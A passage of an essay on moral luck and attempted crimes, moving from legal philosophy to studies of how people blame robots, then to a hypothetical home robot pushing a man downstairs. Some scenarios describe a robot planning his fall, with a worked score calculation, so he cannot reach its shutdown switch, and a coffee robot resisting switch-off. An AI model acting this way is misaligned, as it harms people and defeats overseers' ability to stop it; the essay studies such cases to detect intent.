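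According to Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019), another student objected that Lewis shows at most that a lottery is acceptable and gives no reason to want one. Lewis does mention some advantages, such as that a gallows costs less than a prison, but these mostly disappear if the loser gets a long prison sentence instead of death.

One of Lewis's own footnotes raises another problem for his account. He says that if the victim had an exactly even chance of dying, we could just as well reverse the lottery, so that the offender loses if the victim lives. On his account, it would then be equally just to execute Dum and give Dee the short sentence. Almost nobody who supports the present practice would accept that. They think Dee should be punished more because his victim is dead, which is much closer to Duff's view. Lewis would call this a confusion, and perhaps it is, but then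 his defence of the practice depends on its supporters being wrong about why they have it.

### How the law divides

In England and Wales, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 makes it an offence to do an act "more than merely preparatory" to a crime with the intention of committing it. Buying a gun is merely preparatory, pulling the trigger clearly isn't, and courts must decide about the steps in between. Under the Act, a court can punish an attempt as severely as the completed offence. In practice, Duff says, courts usually give lighter sentences for attempts, and some legal systems, including California's, formally require this.

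The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, treats more conduct as an attempt than English law does. Section 5.01 requires a "substantial step" towards the crime that strongly confirms the person's criminal purpose. The Code lists lying in wait as an example, so a gunman who hides near his victim's front door may already have taken such a step, while in England he could argue that he was still preparing.

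Section 5.05 of the Model Penal Code generally gives an attempt the same grade as the completed crime, so a failed burglar commits as serious an offence as a successful one. The drafters reasoned that a person who needs restraining or reforming needs it about as much whether or not his plan worked. This reasoning is about protecting the public, so someone could accept it without deciding whether failure reduces blame.

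The Code grades most attempts the same as the completed crime, but it makes an exception for the gravest crimes. An attempt at a first-degree felony counts only as a second-degree felony. Murder, the crime that philosophers argue about most, is a first-degree felony, so Pat would still be guilty of a lesser offence than Jill.

### Why an attempt requires intent

Two people throw rubbish off a roof, each realising that someone might be walking below. One person's rubbish injures a passer-by, and the other's lands on the pavement. In English law, the first thrower can be guilty of wounding, for which recklessness is enough. The second isn't guilty even of attempted wounding, because he wasn't trying to wound anyone. Luck matters much more here than it did for Pat, since it decides whether there is any conviction.

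Lawyers often defend this rule by pointing out that in ordinary English, attempting something means trying to do it. Duff thinks this settles very little, because Parliament could call the offence something else. The legal scholar Andrew Ashworth cautions that if every reckless or negligent act that nearly caused harm were a crime, the criminal law would reach too far into ordinary life.

Duff looks for a reason of principle. He thinks a person can be connected to a harm by what she was aiming at or by what actually happened. If the passer-by is injured, the thrower's recklessness is enough to make him responsible for the injury. If nobody is injured, only his aim could connect him to an injury, and he wasn't aiming to injure anyone. Throwing the rubbish onto the pavement was only dangerous, whereas Pat's shot was an attack on her victim even though it missed.

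Duff would apply the same reasoning to someone who is certain that he will cause harm but isn't trying to. Suppose the household in the poisoned-water case had gone on holiday, so nobody drank from the cistern. The man at the pump expected to kill them, but he pumped for his wages, so on Duff's view he was willing to become a murderer without trying to become one. The Model Penal Code is stricter. Under section 5.01, believing that one's act will cause the result is enough for an attempt. The Code seems more convincing here, because the man was willing to let the family die to earn his wages. It also fits better with Cushman's finding that people's judgments depend more on what someone believed than on what he wanted.

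Scottish courts have gone further. In Cawthorne, a man fired shots that killed nobody only by chance, and the court held that "wicked recklessness" was enough for attempted murder, as it would have been for murder if someone had died. Duff thinks this decision was wrong. In England, a manufacturer that recklessly sells a dangerous robot hasn't attempted to hurt anyone, even if the robot nearly does, although the manufacturer may have broken other laws.

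### The video recorder and the suitcase

Pat could have killed her victim, but some attempts could never succeed. In Anderton v Ryan, a woman bought a video recorder that she believed was stolen. There was no proof that it was, and in 1985 the House of Lords decided that she was not guilty of attempting to handle stolen goods. A year later the Lords heard the appeal of a man named Shivpuri, who had carried a suitcase that he thought contained illegal drugs but that actually contained harmless vegetable matter. They upheld his conviction and overruled Anderton v Ryan. Lord Bridge, who had been in the majority in that case, said the earlier decision had been a mistake.

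Since then, English courts have judged a defendant on the facts as he believed them to be. He is guilty of an attempt if his actions would have been a crime had he been right. This rule fits the Control Principle, since neither Shivpuri nor Mrs Ryan controlled whether their beliefs were true.

Duff thinks Mrs Ryan should have been acquitted. She wanted a video recorder, and she got one. She didn't need it to be stolen to achieve her purpose, so she didn't fail at anything she tried to do. Duff would also consider acquitting a man who tried to make cocaine from a powder that couldn't produce it, because he was so far from succeeding.

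Neither argument helps Grace, who put sugar in her friend's coffee believing it was poison. Her friend's survival was a failure from Grace's point of view. She was also not very far from succeeding, because her friend might have died if the label on the container had been right.

An attempt can also be hopeless because the person making it is too weak. Suppose a frail man pushes his much heavier brother at the top of the stairs and can't move him. If he thought he was strong enough to push him down, he is just as culpable as a stronger man would have been, because his state of mind was the same and his weakness is as much a matter of luck as the sugar was. But if he knew he could never move his brother, he probably wasn't trying to push him downstairs at all, and may have been showing that he was angry. Weakness therefore affects blame mainly through what the person believes about it.

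A court might also be lenient with the frail man because he is less dangerous than a strong one. Lewis would let a court punish the more dangerous of two equally wicked people more severely. Section 5.05 of the Model Penal Code allows a court to reduce the grade of an attempt, or in extreme cases dismiss it, if it was so unlikely to succeed that neither the conduct nor the person is a serious danger to the public. Someone who tries to kill his neighbour by sticking pins in a doll might benefit from this. He may hate his neighbour as much as Pat hates her victim, and the court would be lenient only because his method can't work.

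The same is true of the 25-kilogram robot on the stairs, which was too light to knock the man over. If a robot can be blamed at all, this one's lightness doesn't excuse it unless it had information that its push would fail. Its lightness may well make it less dangerous, but how dangerous it is and how much blame it deserves are separate questions.

### When to judge by results

Consequentialists can approach Pat's case differently, by asking which way of praising and blaming people leads to better behaviour. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, argues that we should sometimes judge by results and sometimes by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. He defines a good intention as an intention to choose the action with the highest expected value, so he uses the word "intention" more narrowly than Duff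 does.

His main example is a girl called Mariko, whose family lives by fishing. The family would leave the fish to suffocate, so she volunteers to kill them quickly by destroying their brains. She succeeds 99% of the time. In the other 1% she misses, and the fish flops about for a minute, perhaps in more pain than if she had left it alone. Tomasik gives suffocation a value of 0, a quick death +1 and a botched one −1. The expected value of Mariko's method is then:

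0.99 × (+1) + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

This is better than 0, so she should carry on. Tomasik points out that she could learn this without any calculation. Suppose she feels good after each quick death and equally bad after each botched one. Over hundreds of fish, her sense of how well the method works will settle at around 0.98. He models this on Q-learning, in which a computer program estimates how good each action is and adjusts the estimate slightly after every result. Blaming Mariko for each botched fish does no lasting damage, because the praise for the other ninety-nine in every hundred outweighs it.

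This works because she kills a great many fish and a single mistake does little harm. If a botched attempt instead had a value of −1,000, the expected value would be 0.99 − 10, or −9.01, and she ought to stop at once. But there would be about a 60% chance that her first fifty attempts all went well (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), so anyone judging her by results would probably still be praising her.

When there are few trials and a failure would be disastrous, Tomasik recommends judging by expected value. He borrows an example from Noam Chomsky, who argued that the leaders responsible for the Cuban Missile Crisis don't escape blame just because no nuclear war followed. Nobody could have repeated the crisis to learn how often it would end badly.

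Judging by expected value is risky because people can be overconfident about their predictions, or adjust them to justify what they already wanted to do. Results are harder to manipulate, which is one reason Tomasik prefers to judge small, frequent actions by them. He also thinks we should keep learning from results even when we don't judge by them. For example, someone who tosses a supposedly fair coin and keeps getting heads should eventually doubt that it's fair.

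This reasoning applies easily to Pat. We already know what bullets do to people, so we don't need repeated trials to judge her decision. Firing at someone has a terrible expected value, whether or not the shot hits. Tomasik's argument therefore supports condemning her as strongly as we condemn Jill. But he treats blame as a way of influencing what people do, so he gives no reason to think that Pat deserves it. Duff and Zimmerman could both accept his expected-value reasoning and still disagree about what she deserves.

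His rule is more useful to someone who has to decide what to do next. If a home robot sometimes knocks a plastic cup off the table, its owner can reasonably wait to see how often it happens. The man on the stairs has been through only three evenings, and a fall could kill him, so he would be foolish to wait for an injury before drawing any conclusions.

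## Robots in experiments: how people judge a machine's intentions and outcomes

Peter Kahn and colleagues had people play a game in which a robot wrongly assessed their performance and kept them from winning a $20 prize. Afterwards, 65% of them held the robot morally accountable to some degree, as van der Woerdt and Haselager report in *When robots appear to have a mind*. In experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues, about 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms. So the philosopher Robert Sparrow's claim that we typically "baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine was at least partly wrong as a prediction about ordinary people.

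These people may be mistaken, but that is a separate question from how they judge. If they judge robots as they judge Grace and her coffee, what a robot believed or wanted should matter more to them than whether anyone got hurt.

### Jarvis and the fertiliser

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested this with a story about a potato farm. Jarvis manages the fields for a company and uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield. The fertiliser pollutes the groundwater, which Jarvis knows in only half of the versions. Then either the season is dry and many people nearby become seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody's health suffers.

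Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". Stuart and Kneer included the company because people already blame companies, even though it is controversial whether companies have mental states. There were twelve versions in all, and each of the 513 American participants read one. They rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how far they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

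Knowledge affected the ratings far more than any other factor. The table shows the share of variation in ratings that each factor explained, after excluding variation due to the other factors.

| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution | 18.9% | 21.9% |
| Whether anyone became ill | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot | 0.1% | 3.8% |

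These percentages are lower than Cushman's partly because they also include disagreement among people who read the same version. The important result is the ranking, which matches his for wrongness. Participants thought spreading the fertiliser was much worse if done knowingly, and about equally bad whether a person, a company or a robot did it.

The 0.2% for blame is more surprising, because Cushman found that outcomes had a considerable effect on blame. But this figure is an average over all three kinds of agent, and the effects went in opposite directions. When Jarvis didn't know about the pollution, participants blamed the human and the company more if people became ill, as Cushman would expect, but tended to blame the robot less.

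Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really do attribute knowledge to robots, rather than saying that a robot "knows" something only as a figure of speech, as they might say that a car wants to turn left. To test this, they showed participants the story again with four statements: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. If participants had meant "knew" only as a metaphor, they should have preferred the more cautious statements for the robot, but they showed no such preference.

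This conclusion is a little too strong. The story includes the words "Jarvis knows this", so participants may simply have repeated what they had read. In the robot versions, ratings of the statements with and without quotation marks were almost perfectly correlated (0.968, where 1 is perfect), so many participants may have treated them as the same question.

### More blame when nobody is hurt

Participants blamed the robot less when the fertiliser made people ill than when the rain protected everyone. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because people usually blame someone more for a bad result. But even when nobody became ill, participants blamed a robot that knew about the pollution somewhat less than a human who knew.

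The evidence for the effect is fairly weak. When the robot knew about the pollution, the difference in blame between the two outcomes had a p-value of .047, just under the conventional threshold of .05. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the outcome had no effect on blame. When the robot didn't know, the p-value was .078, above the threshold. Only about 45 people read each robot version, and Stuart and Kneer had not predicted the effect.

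Both comparisons suggested that harm lowers blame for the robot, and because they used different participants, they are better evidence together than either is alone. There is also strong evidence (p < .001) that the outcome affected blame for the robot differently from blame for the human and the company. But part of that difference comes from harm raising blame for the human and the company, so it doesn't establish that harm lowers blame for robots.

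Research on self-driving cars seems to show the opposite. According to Stuart and Kneer, Joo-Wha Hong found that people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver for the same accident, and that the gap grew with the harm done. Both results could be right, because comparing bad accidents with worse ones is different from comparing harm with no harm. Still, it would be rash to assume that people generally blame robots less when they do more damage.

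### Three possible explanations

In their published paper, Stuart and Kneer explain the inverse outcome effect by the responsibility gap. On their account, when people have become ill, readers play down the robot's guilt because they are still looking for a human to answer for the illness. If everyone is healthy, readers don't need to find such a person and are free to blame the robot.

In a preprint of the paper, Stuart and Kneer also considered two explanations based on what blame is for. First, people may use blame to teach. When harm is avoided by luck, they blame the robot so that it will act more responsibly, but after a disaster they look for the human whose behaviour they think was the real cause and try to change that behaviour instead. Second, people may use blame to deter others. Publicly unplugging a robot won't deter other robots, so they look for a human to punish. Stuart and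 Kneer note that this second explanation doesn't show why people blame the robot so much when no harm occurs.

The responsibility gap is also the explanation closest to blame blocking, Cushman's account of the poppy-seed story. Readers of the fertiliser story may likewise look for someone to blame only when there is an illness to explain, and they may blame the people who put the robot in charge of the fields rather than the robot itself.

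All three explanations depend on readers having some human in mind, but readers in the experiment judged only Jarvis. A better test would also have them rate how much blame Shill & Co. and the robot's maker deserve. If readers are shifting blame from the robot to the humans behind it, they should blame the humans more and the robot less after an illness.

Another, simpler possibility is that participants blamed the robot less because they had come to doubt that it knew about the pollution. Both stories said outright that Jarvis knew, but when people became ill, participants rated the robot as knowing less than the human did. When nobody became ill, they rated the two about equally. Stuart and Kneer think this explanation is plausible but untested, and it leaves open why an illness would make anyone doubt what a robot knew.

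If the effect is real, a company whose robot has injured someone might find it harder to shift the blame onto the machine than critics fear, because earlier research found that the more people blame an AI system, the less they blame its owners, users and designers. The effect would be more worrying in a robot that learns from what people say to it. If its owners scold it more for risks that cause no harm than for risks that do, it could learn to prefer the behaviour that hurts people.

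### Running a risk without aiming at harm

The fertiliser was for growing potatoes, and Jarvis was never trying to poison anyone. The pollution was a side-effect that Jarvis foresaw in half the versions but not in the rest. In Duff's terms, Jarvis, like the man at the pump, attempted no harm.

The participants seem to have understood this. Even when Jarvis knew about the pollution, their average agreement that Jarvis wanted it was below the midpoint of the scale. Pat's plan failed when her victim moved, but the rain didn't thwart any plan. The rain also left the groundwater very slightly polluted, so the "no harm" version includes slight damage to the environment but none to anyone's health.

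We therefore can't infer from the inverse outcome effect how people would judge a robot that pushes a man and fails to knock him down. Based on the responsibility gap, we might guess that the family of the man on the stairs would blame the maker if he broke his wrist, but be content to blame the robot if he kept his footing. This guess seems plausible, but it wasn't tested in the potato story.

The preprint lists a question that might have helped, asking whether Jarvis "intentionally polluted the groundwater", but the published paper doesn't include it. Even a clear yes would have been ambiguous, since "intentionally" can also cover foreseen side-effects.

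### Robots that attack

The experiments in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020) leave less doubt about what the robot is doing. In the first, 125 people read about an elderly man who trips while walking and a care robot that either attacks him or fails to support him. On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), they rated the attack 2.42 on average and the failure to help 4.38.

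The same readers tended to doubt that the robot meant to attack. On a scale from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional), they rated the attack 2.86 on average and the failure to help 2.40, which is not a reliable difference. So people can condemn what a robot does while doubting that it acted on purpose. Even if the neighbours are outraged by what happened on the stairs, they may not think the robot wanted to hurt anyone.

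Seeing an attack made a large difference. In a second experiment, 112 people looked at pictures, and those who saw the robot attack the man with a club rated the attack 5.89 for intentionality. In a third, 129 people watched short animations in which a robot or a human either kicked the man in the back or ran to help him as he fell. The kick averaged 6.30 for intentionality and 1.61 on the scale from wrong to right. Neither rating differed reliably between human and robot attackers.

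The man falls in both kinds of animation, so the result isn't simply due to a worse outcome. But the attacker's kick causes the fall, whereas the helper doesn't, so the design can't separate the effect of the attacker's intention from the effect of having done the damage. Swiderska and Küster didn't include a kick that missed, which would have helped to separate the two.

Swiderska and Küster mainly wanted to know whether an attack makes a robot seem to have more of a mind. In the stories and animations, participants credited attacking robots with less consciousness and less agency, a measure that included planning actions and telling right from wrong. In the pictures, participants rated the attacker lower only on the capacity for feelings and experiences. This is the opposite of the pattern in fiction, where a machine that turns on its owner has often just become conscious. The researchers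 compare the result to dehumanisation, in which people regard a cruel person as less than fully human.

In these experiments, participants judged the attacking robots most harshly and thought they had the least mind, which complicates Stuart and Kneer's suggestion that people blame robots because they attribute mental states to them. The findings may still be compatible, because Swiderska and Küster asked about wrongness rather than blame, and about general abilities rather than what the robot knew or wanted at that moment. A viewer who saw a robot kick an old man could also conclude from the kick that it doesn't understand right from wrong.

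Viewers of the animations also rated the man's suffering lower when he appeared with a robot (5.68 out of 7) than with a human (6.09). If people take injuries less seriously when a machine inflicts them, the outcome might count for less when they judge a robot than when they judge a person. The difference is small, and Swiderska and Küster treat it as exploratory.

### A threat, and a bad intention that turns out well

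In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) made the robot the target. They showed each of 253 people one picture of a human or robotic face, with a hand either offering it a flower or pointing a taser at it. In half of the pictures, the face had a burn. A taser pointed at an unburned face is a threat of harm that hasn't happened, so the study is relevant to failed attempts.

Again, 1 meant definitely wrong and 7 definitely right:

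| | Burned face | Unburned face |
|---|---|---|
| **Taser, human target** | 2.16 | 2.44 |
| **Taser, robot target** | 3.54 | 3.72 |
| **Flower, human target** | 4.76 | 5.35 |
| **Flower, robot target** | 4.21 | 4.50 |

Participants cared much more about whether the hand held a taser or a flower than about whether the face had a burn, which had no reliable effect. They also thought it considerably less wrong to threaten a robot than a human. Outcomes may still matter, because the picture doesn't show that the taser caused the burn. The unburned version doesn't show a failed attack either, since the person with the taser may be about to fire it. Küster and Swiderska's results therefore support the importance of apparent intentions, but they don't show how people judge a robot's own intentions.

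*Well, at least it tried* (2017), a student thesis from Radboud University, has a better design for that. Viewers watched video clips in which a robot seemed to have a good or bad intention and then produced a good or bad outcome. In one of the four combinations, the robot appeared to mean harm but did some good. Intentions and outcomes both affected viewers' judgments of how ethical the robot's action was, but intentions had the stronger influence. This was true in scenes about care and harm and in scenes about authority and respect.

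These results resemble those for human characters, including the ratings Gan and colleagues collected in Beijing. They also give some reason to doubt that the inverse outcome effect is general, because bad outcomes made viewers' evaluations worse, as they usually do. However, viewers rated how ethical an action seemed, and people could think a robot's action worse after an injury while blaming someone or something else. The thesis is student work, so it should carry less weight than the published experiments, but it comes closer to the case of a robot that intends harm and fails to cause it.

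### Dropping a giraffe and throwing it away

A robot's failure can change how people judge it, depending on why it seems to have failed. The psychologist Bernard Weiner observed that we tend to feel sorry for a student who fails a test after studying hard, and annoyed with one who fails because he went to parties. We assume people can control their effort but not their ability.

Van der Woerdt and Haselager tested whether this also holds for robots. They showed 63 people seven videos of a NAO, a small humanoid robot, failing at simple tasks. In one video, the robot was supposed to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half the viewers saw it drop the giraffe on the way, as if it lacked the ability. The others saw it grasp the giraffe properly and then throw it aside.

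Viewers credited the robots that seemed not to try with more agency, meaning control over what they did, than the others (2.80 versus 2.12 on a five-point scale). They also blamed them more (2.04 versus 1.55) and felt more disappointed. But they were no angrier, and no more inclined to put the robot away or sell it. According to Weiner's theory, people usually do get angry when they see another person fail through laziness.

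The viewers may have been reacting to odd behaviour rather than to effort. A robot that throws a toy away is more surprising than one that drops it, and the difference in blame disappeared once van der Woerdt and Haselager took account of how predictable the robots seemed.

Weiner's distinction also works differently when the task is harmful. Lack of ability excuses the robot that drops the giraffe because putting toys in a box is a good thing to try. The robot on the stairs also failed through lack of ability, as it was too light to knock the man over, but nobody who thought it was trying to injure him would feel sorry for it. In an attempt to hurt someone, a half-hearted effort, rather than a lack of ability, should count in the attacker's favour. The toy experiment can't test this because none of its robots tried to do harm.

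Van der Woerdt and Haselager asked only one question about danger. At the end, viewers rated how likely the robot was to seriously harm someone, and those who had seen it throw things away gave about the same rating as those who had seen it drop them. Viewers could therefore blame a robot more without thinking it more dangerous, though perhaps only because a NAO is small and the object was a toy.

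### How the wording changes the judgment

Most of these studies rely on written descriptions, and descriptions of robots can easily imply that they have minds. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) examined this in seven experiments with short stories about a robot or a human whose action had good or bad consequences.

When the stories used mental-state language, participants held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but thought its action equally intentional in both cases. For a human, bad consequences raised both ratings. When the researchers removed the mental-state language and made the question about responsibility clearer, participants instead saw more intention in actions with good consequences and gave more praise for them, whether a human or a robot had acted.

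The researchers suggest that when a story doesn't mention a guilty state of mind, readers may charitably assume that a bad outcome was a mistake. That interpretation is reasonable, but the experimenters changed the question as well as the stories, so the wording of the stories may not explain the whole reversal.

Swiderska and Küster found no such effect in their experiment with written stories. Half of their readers learned what the care robot did and what was going on in its mind, and the other half learned only what it did. The two groups did not differ significantly in how wrong or how intentional they judged the robot's behaviour to be. Perhaps an attack on an elderly man is hard to interpret charitably however it is described, whereas a side-effect or a clumsy movement leaves more room for doubt.

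The fertiliser story is at the other extreme, because it states that the robot knows about the pollution and can make its own decisions. Stuart and Kneer's results show that knowledge matters to people's judgments once they accept that a robot has it, but not that people would have concluded that Jarvis knew about the pollution by watching it work in the field.

People could judge the staircase episode very differently for the same reason. If the man tells a friend that the robot waited until his hands were full and then went for him, he has already attributed a plan to it. A technician could say that the robot stood still for a while and then moved forward into an obstacle. Both accounts fit the second evening, but the friend would probably be more forgiving after hearing the technician's.

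## The robot on the stairs: when a machine can be said to try, and to be responsible

A technician who wants to know why the robot ran into the man has at least four explanations to consider.

The robot may have a sensor fault. If its cameras lose track of a man carrying a laundry basket, it will drive into him because its map shows an empty landing.

The robot may have misread a task. Suppose the man once told it to take things from him whenever his hands were full. It waits until he picks up the basket, then comes to take it from him and overshoots by a few centimetres.

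Someone may have told it to push him, perhaps a nephew who expects to inherit the house and knows how to instruct the robot.

Or the robot may have made a plan that requires him to fall. Suppose he comes upstairs every evening and presses a switch on the landing that shuts the robot down before it has finished cleaning. A robot that had learned to get its cleaning done might push him down the stairs to keep him from reaching the switch, without any hostility towards him.

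| Explanation | What the logs would contain | What a test would show | What would change after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensor fault** | No person at the point of contact, or a person in the wrong place | The robot also hits a dummy on a flat floor, and stops doing so with a new sensor | Nothing that makes a fall more likely, except by chance |
| **Misread task** | A person in the right place, and a goal such as taking the basket | The robot goes to the basket when someone puts it on the floor | New ways of reaching the basket |
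| **Instruction** | A command, with a time and a user account | The robot leaves the man alone once someone cancels the command | New commands, or new ways of carrying out the old one |
| **Plan that requires a fall** | A predicted fall that raises the plan's score | The robot leaves the man alone once the switch no longer works | Moments and angles at which he is more likely to fall |

A robot that comes from the side after failing from the front is probably pursuing a goal, but that goal could be to reach the basket, which may be easier from the side. More than one explanation could also be true. A faulty sensor could explain the first evening and a misread task the second, or the nephew could have said only "get him out of the way" and left the robot to work out how.

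Logs may not settle the matter either. According to Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, the robots now entering homes and hospitals run on foundation models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and invent their plans as they go. The technician can read a plan that is in words, but the words may leave out whatever made the robot move at that moment. It is often difficult or impossible to determine how a system trained on huge amounts of data makes its decisions, according to *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an article in the New South Wales Bar Association's *Bar News*. So the technician should also run tests, preferably with a dummy.

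### Four kinds of intent

Hal Ashton has turned criminal courts' decisions about what counts as intending a result into definitions for algorithms. He has in mind programs that learn their own behaviour. If a programmer wrote every step, we can usually just ask what the programmer intended. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) check their own definition against Ashton's requirements in *The Reasons that Agents Act*.

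An algorithm has *direct intent* if it could have acted differently, could detect the result, foresaw that its action might cause the result, and acted in order to cause it. The result doesn't have to be likely. A gunman who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Likewise, a 25-kilogram robot could directly intend to knock a man over if it predicted a slight chance of success. If it predicted no chance at all, it couldn't have intended his fall, whatever an onlooker thought.

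*Means-end intent* covers the steps an agent must take to reach its aim. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It needs to get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off too early. It intends each of these steps if it carries them out. The law treats means as intended just as much as ends. In an English case from 1960, a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption was still guilty, because corrupting the mayor was part of his plan. A robot that pushed the man on the stairs to keep him away from the switch would intend the fall in this sense.

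*Oblique intent* covers side-effects that the agent doesn't need but regards as almost certain if its plan works. The usual example is someone who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money, knowing that the explosion will kill the passengers. The bomber obliquely intends their deaths even if the bomb is unreliable. Similarly, a robot that was unlikely to knock the man over could still obliquely intend a broken bone if it predicted that a fall down those stairs would almost certainly break one. An agent doesn't obliquely intend a result that it is trying to prevent. A surgical robot that operates on a patient who would otherwise certainly die doesn't intend his death, even if the operation will probably kill him.

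*Ulterior intent* is an intention to do something later if the right circumstances arise. The robot had ulterior intent while it stood still on the second evening if it was already committed to pushing the man once his hands were full, and if that push would itself be intentional. Having the plan only as an option wouldn't be enough. Ulterior intent is easier to check for in a robot than in a person, because an engineer can load the same software into a simulator, show it a man with a laundry basket and see what it does.

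If the cause was a sensor fault, the robot had none of these kinds of intent towards the man. If the robot misread its task, it directly intends to take the basket, and the bump is an accident unless the robot foresaw it. If the nephew gave the order, he directly intends the fall. The robot may intend it too, as a means of obeying him.

### Testing what the robot was after

Ward and colleagues propose a test for intention. Informally, an agent intended to cause a result if it would have been just as willing to do something else, provided the result was still guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

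The same reasoning works with numbers. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for finishing its cleaning and loses 1 point for the effort of a push. It estimates a 20% chance that a push will make the man fall, and if he doesn't fall, he will switch it off. Its expected score is:

- if it pushes him: 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1
- if it stays still: 0

So it pushes him. Now suppose he would fall in exactly the cases where a push would have knocked him over, even if the robot stays still. Staying still is now worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is better than pushing, so the robot no longer has a reason to push. This means it intended the fall. If we instead guarantee him a broken wrist but no fall, he can still press the switch with his other hand. Staying still is again worth 0 and the robot still prefers to push, so it didn't intend to break his wrist.

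This matters for deciding whether the robot attempted harm, because the harm in question is an injury. If the robot needs only one more minute to finish, a fall may delay the man long enough, even if it doesn't injure him. If it needs another hour, an unhurt man would climb back up and press the switch, so the injury, as well as the fall, becomes a means of finishing.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach a similar result in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They discuss a version of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back to the main line, so the trolley will stop before it reaches the five people only if it hits the man on the loop. They conclude that someone who diverts the trolley intends to hit the man but not to kill him. But if the case is described without separating the collision from the death, their definition implies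 that the person diverting the trolley intends the death. They think the second description suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. A technician would likewise have to find out whether the robot's predictions treat a fall and an injury as separate outcomes.

Ward and colleagues adapted Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition because they thought it sometimes counted the wrong outcomes as intended. They describe a video service that aims to keep people watching, and whose users occasionally fall asleep with the app running. Under the older definition, the service intends this because it is the best outcome for the service, even though the service can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the newer one, an agent can intend only what it believes it can influence. If the man trips over the cat before the robot reaches him, the robot didn't intend that fall, even if it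 served the robot's goal.

Having a plan also doesn't make every collision part of it. Both papers use an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to run him over. Similarly, even if the robot had already planned the fall on the first evening, a bump caused by a slipping wheel wouldn't have been an attempt.

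We usually don't know a robot's scores, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses only behaviour. The observer guarantees a result in advance and sees whether the agent changes what it does. Other researchers trained a program in the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin right in front of it, the program ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, so it hadn't been trying to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did go after them.

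A tester could disable the switch on the landing and tell the robot on the stairs that it no longer works. If the robot then leaves the dummy alone, it was probably pushing to avoid being switched off. The tester could also move the switch and the dummy to a corridor with no stairs. A robot that still pushes there may only be trying to move the dummy away from the switch.

These tests can mislead. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an older language model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken at face value, this result means that the model had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, naming the explosive made the model either recognise what the text was or give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a robot that its switch no longer works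 could likewise change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to what it intended. The test also works best on systems that adapt sensibly to changes in their surroundings, and a robot with a faulty camera may not.

Ward and colleagues' definition also leaves out oblique intent. Like Duff, they would say that a robot pushing past the man to reach its charger doesn't intend his fall, even if it is certain that he will fall. By Ashton's legal definition, the robot obliquely intends it. A court that relied only on Ward and colleagues' test would therefore miss a robot that was willing to make a man fall down the stairs to reach its charger.

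### Can't we just make the robot harmless?

An engineer might argue that the robot's intentions don't matter if we limit its speed and strength and put a gate across the stairs, because then it can't hurt the man.

This view has much in its favor. Barez wants safety measures that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and an emergency brake that doesn't depend on the AI. We can install these without first settling what the robot intends. If a robot couldn't hurt anyone in any way, we wouldn't need to ask about its intentions to protect people.

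It is difficult to find every way in which a useful robot could cause harm. A gate would stop the robot from pushing the man downstairs, but if it still needed him to fall, it might leave the laundry basket in a dark doorway instead. Carrying a basket takes little strength, and we want the robot to be able to do it. If the robot was following a plan, the technician has to change whatever made the fall worth planning, or expect the robot to try another way.

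Some acts are also wrong only because of their purpose. American law forbids "spoofing", placing an order on a financial market while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. Traders often cancel orders for honest reasons. A bank can't prevent spoofing by taking away its trading program's ability to place and cancel orders, because then the program couldn't trade.

It would be hard to tell from movement alone whether a robot tried to cause harm. In Barez's example, a robot pours boiling water from a kettle, and the tilt, flow and path of the water can be the same whether it lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Barez uses the example to show that a movement's safety depends on its surroundings, but it also applies to intention. A robot that scalds a child may not have detected the hand, or it may have poured because the hand was there.

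A failed attack with a kettle could even look like help. Suppose the robot aims at the child's hand, but the child reaches for a biscuit and the water lands in a mug behind where the hand was. Anyone who walked in then would think the robot was making tea. To tell whether it was trying to scald the child, we would have to know whether it would have followed the hand to a different place or still poured into the mug.

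Whether a robot can attack someone may also matter to a person who defends himself. Hörnle (2024), in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, considers someone who shoots down an expensive drone to stop it taking pictures. German law allows people to destroy valuable property in self-defence, even to protect something less important, but only against an "unlawful attack". It isn't clear whether the attacker has to be human. If it does have to be, a guest who smashed the robot to avoid a bruise might have to show that the bruise was worse than the loss of the robot.

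### Why trying isn't enough for blame

If the tests show that the robot planned the man's fall, it tried to make him fall, at least in the sense that Ward and colleagues define, but this doesn't settle whether it is responsible.

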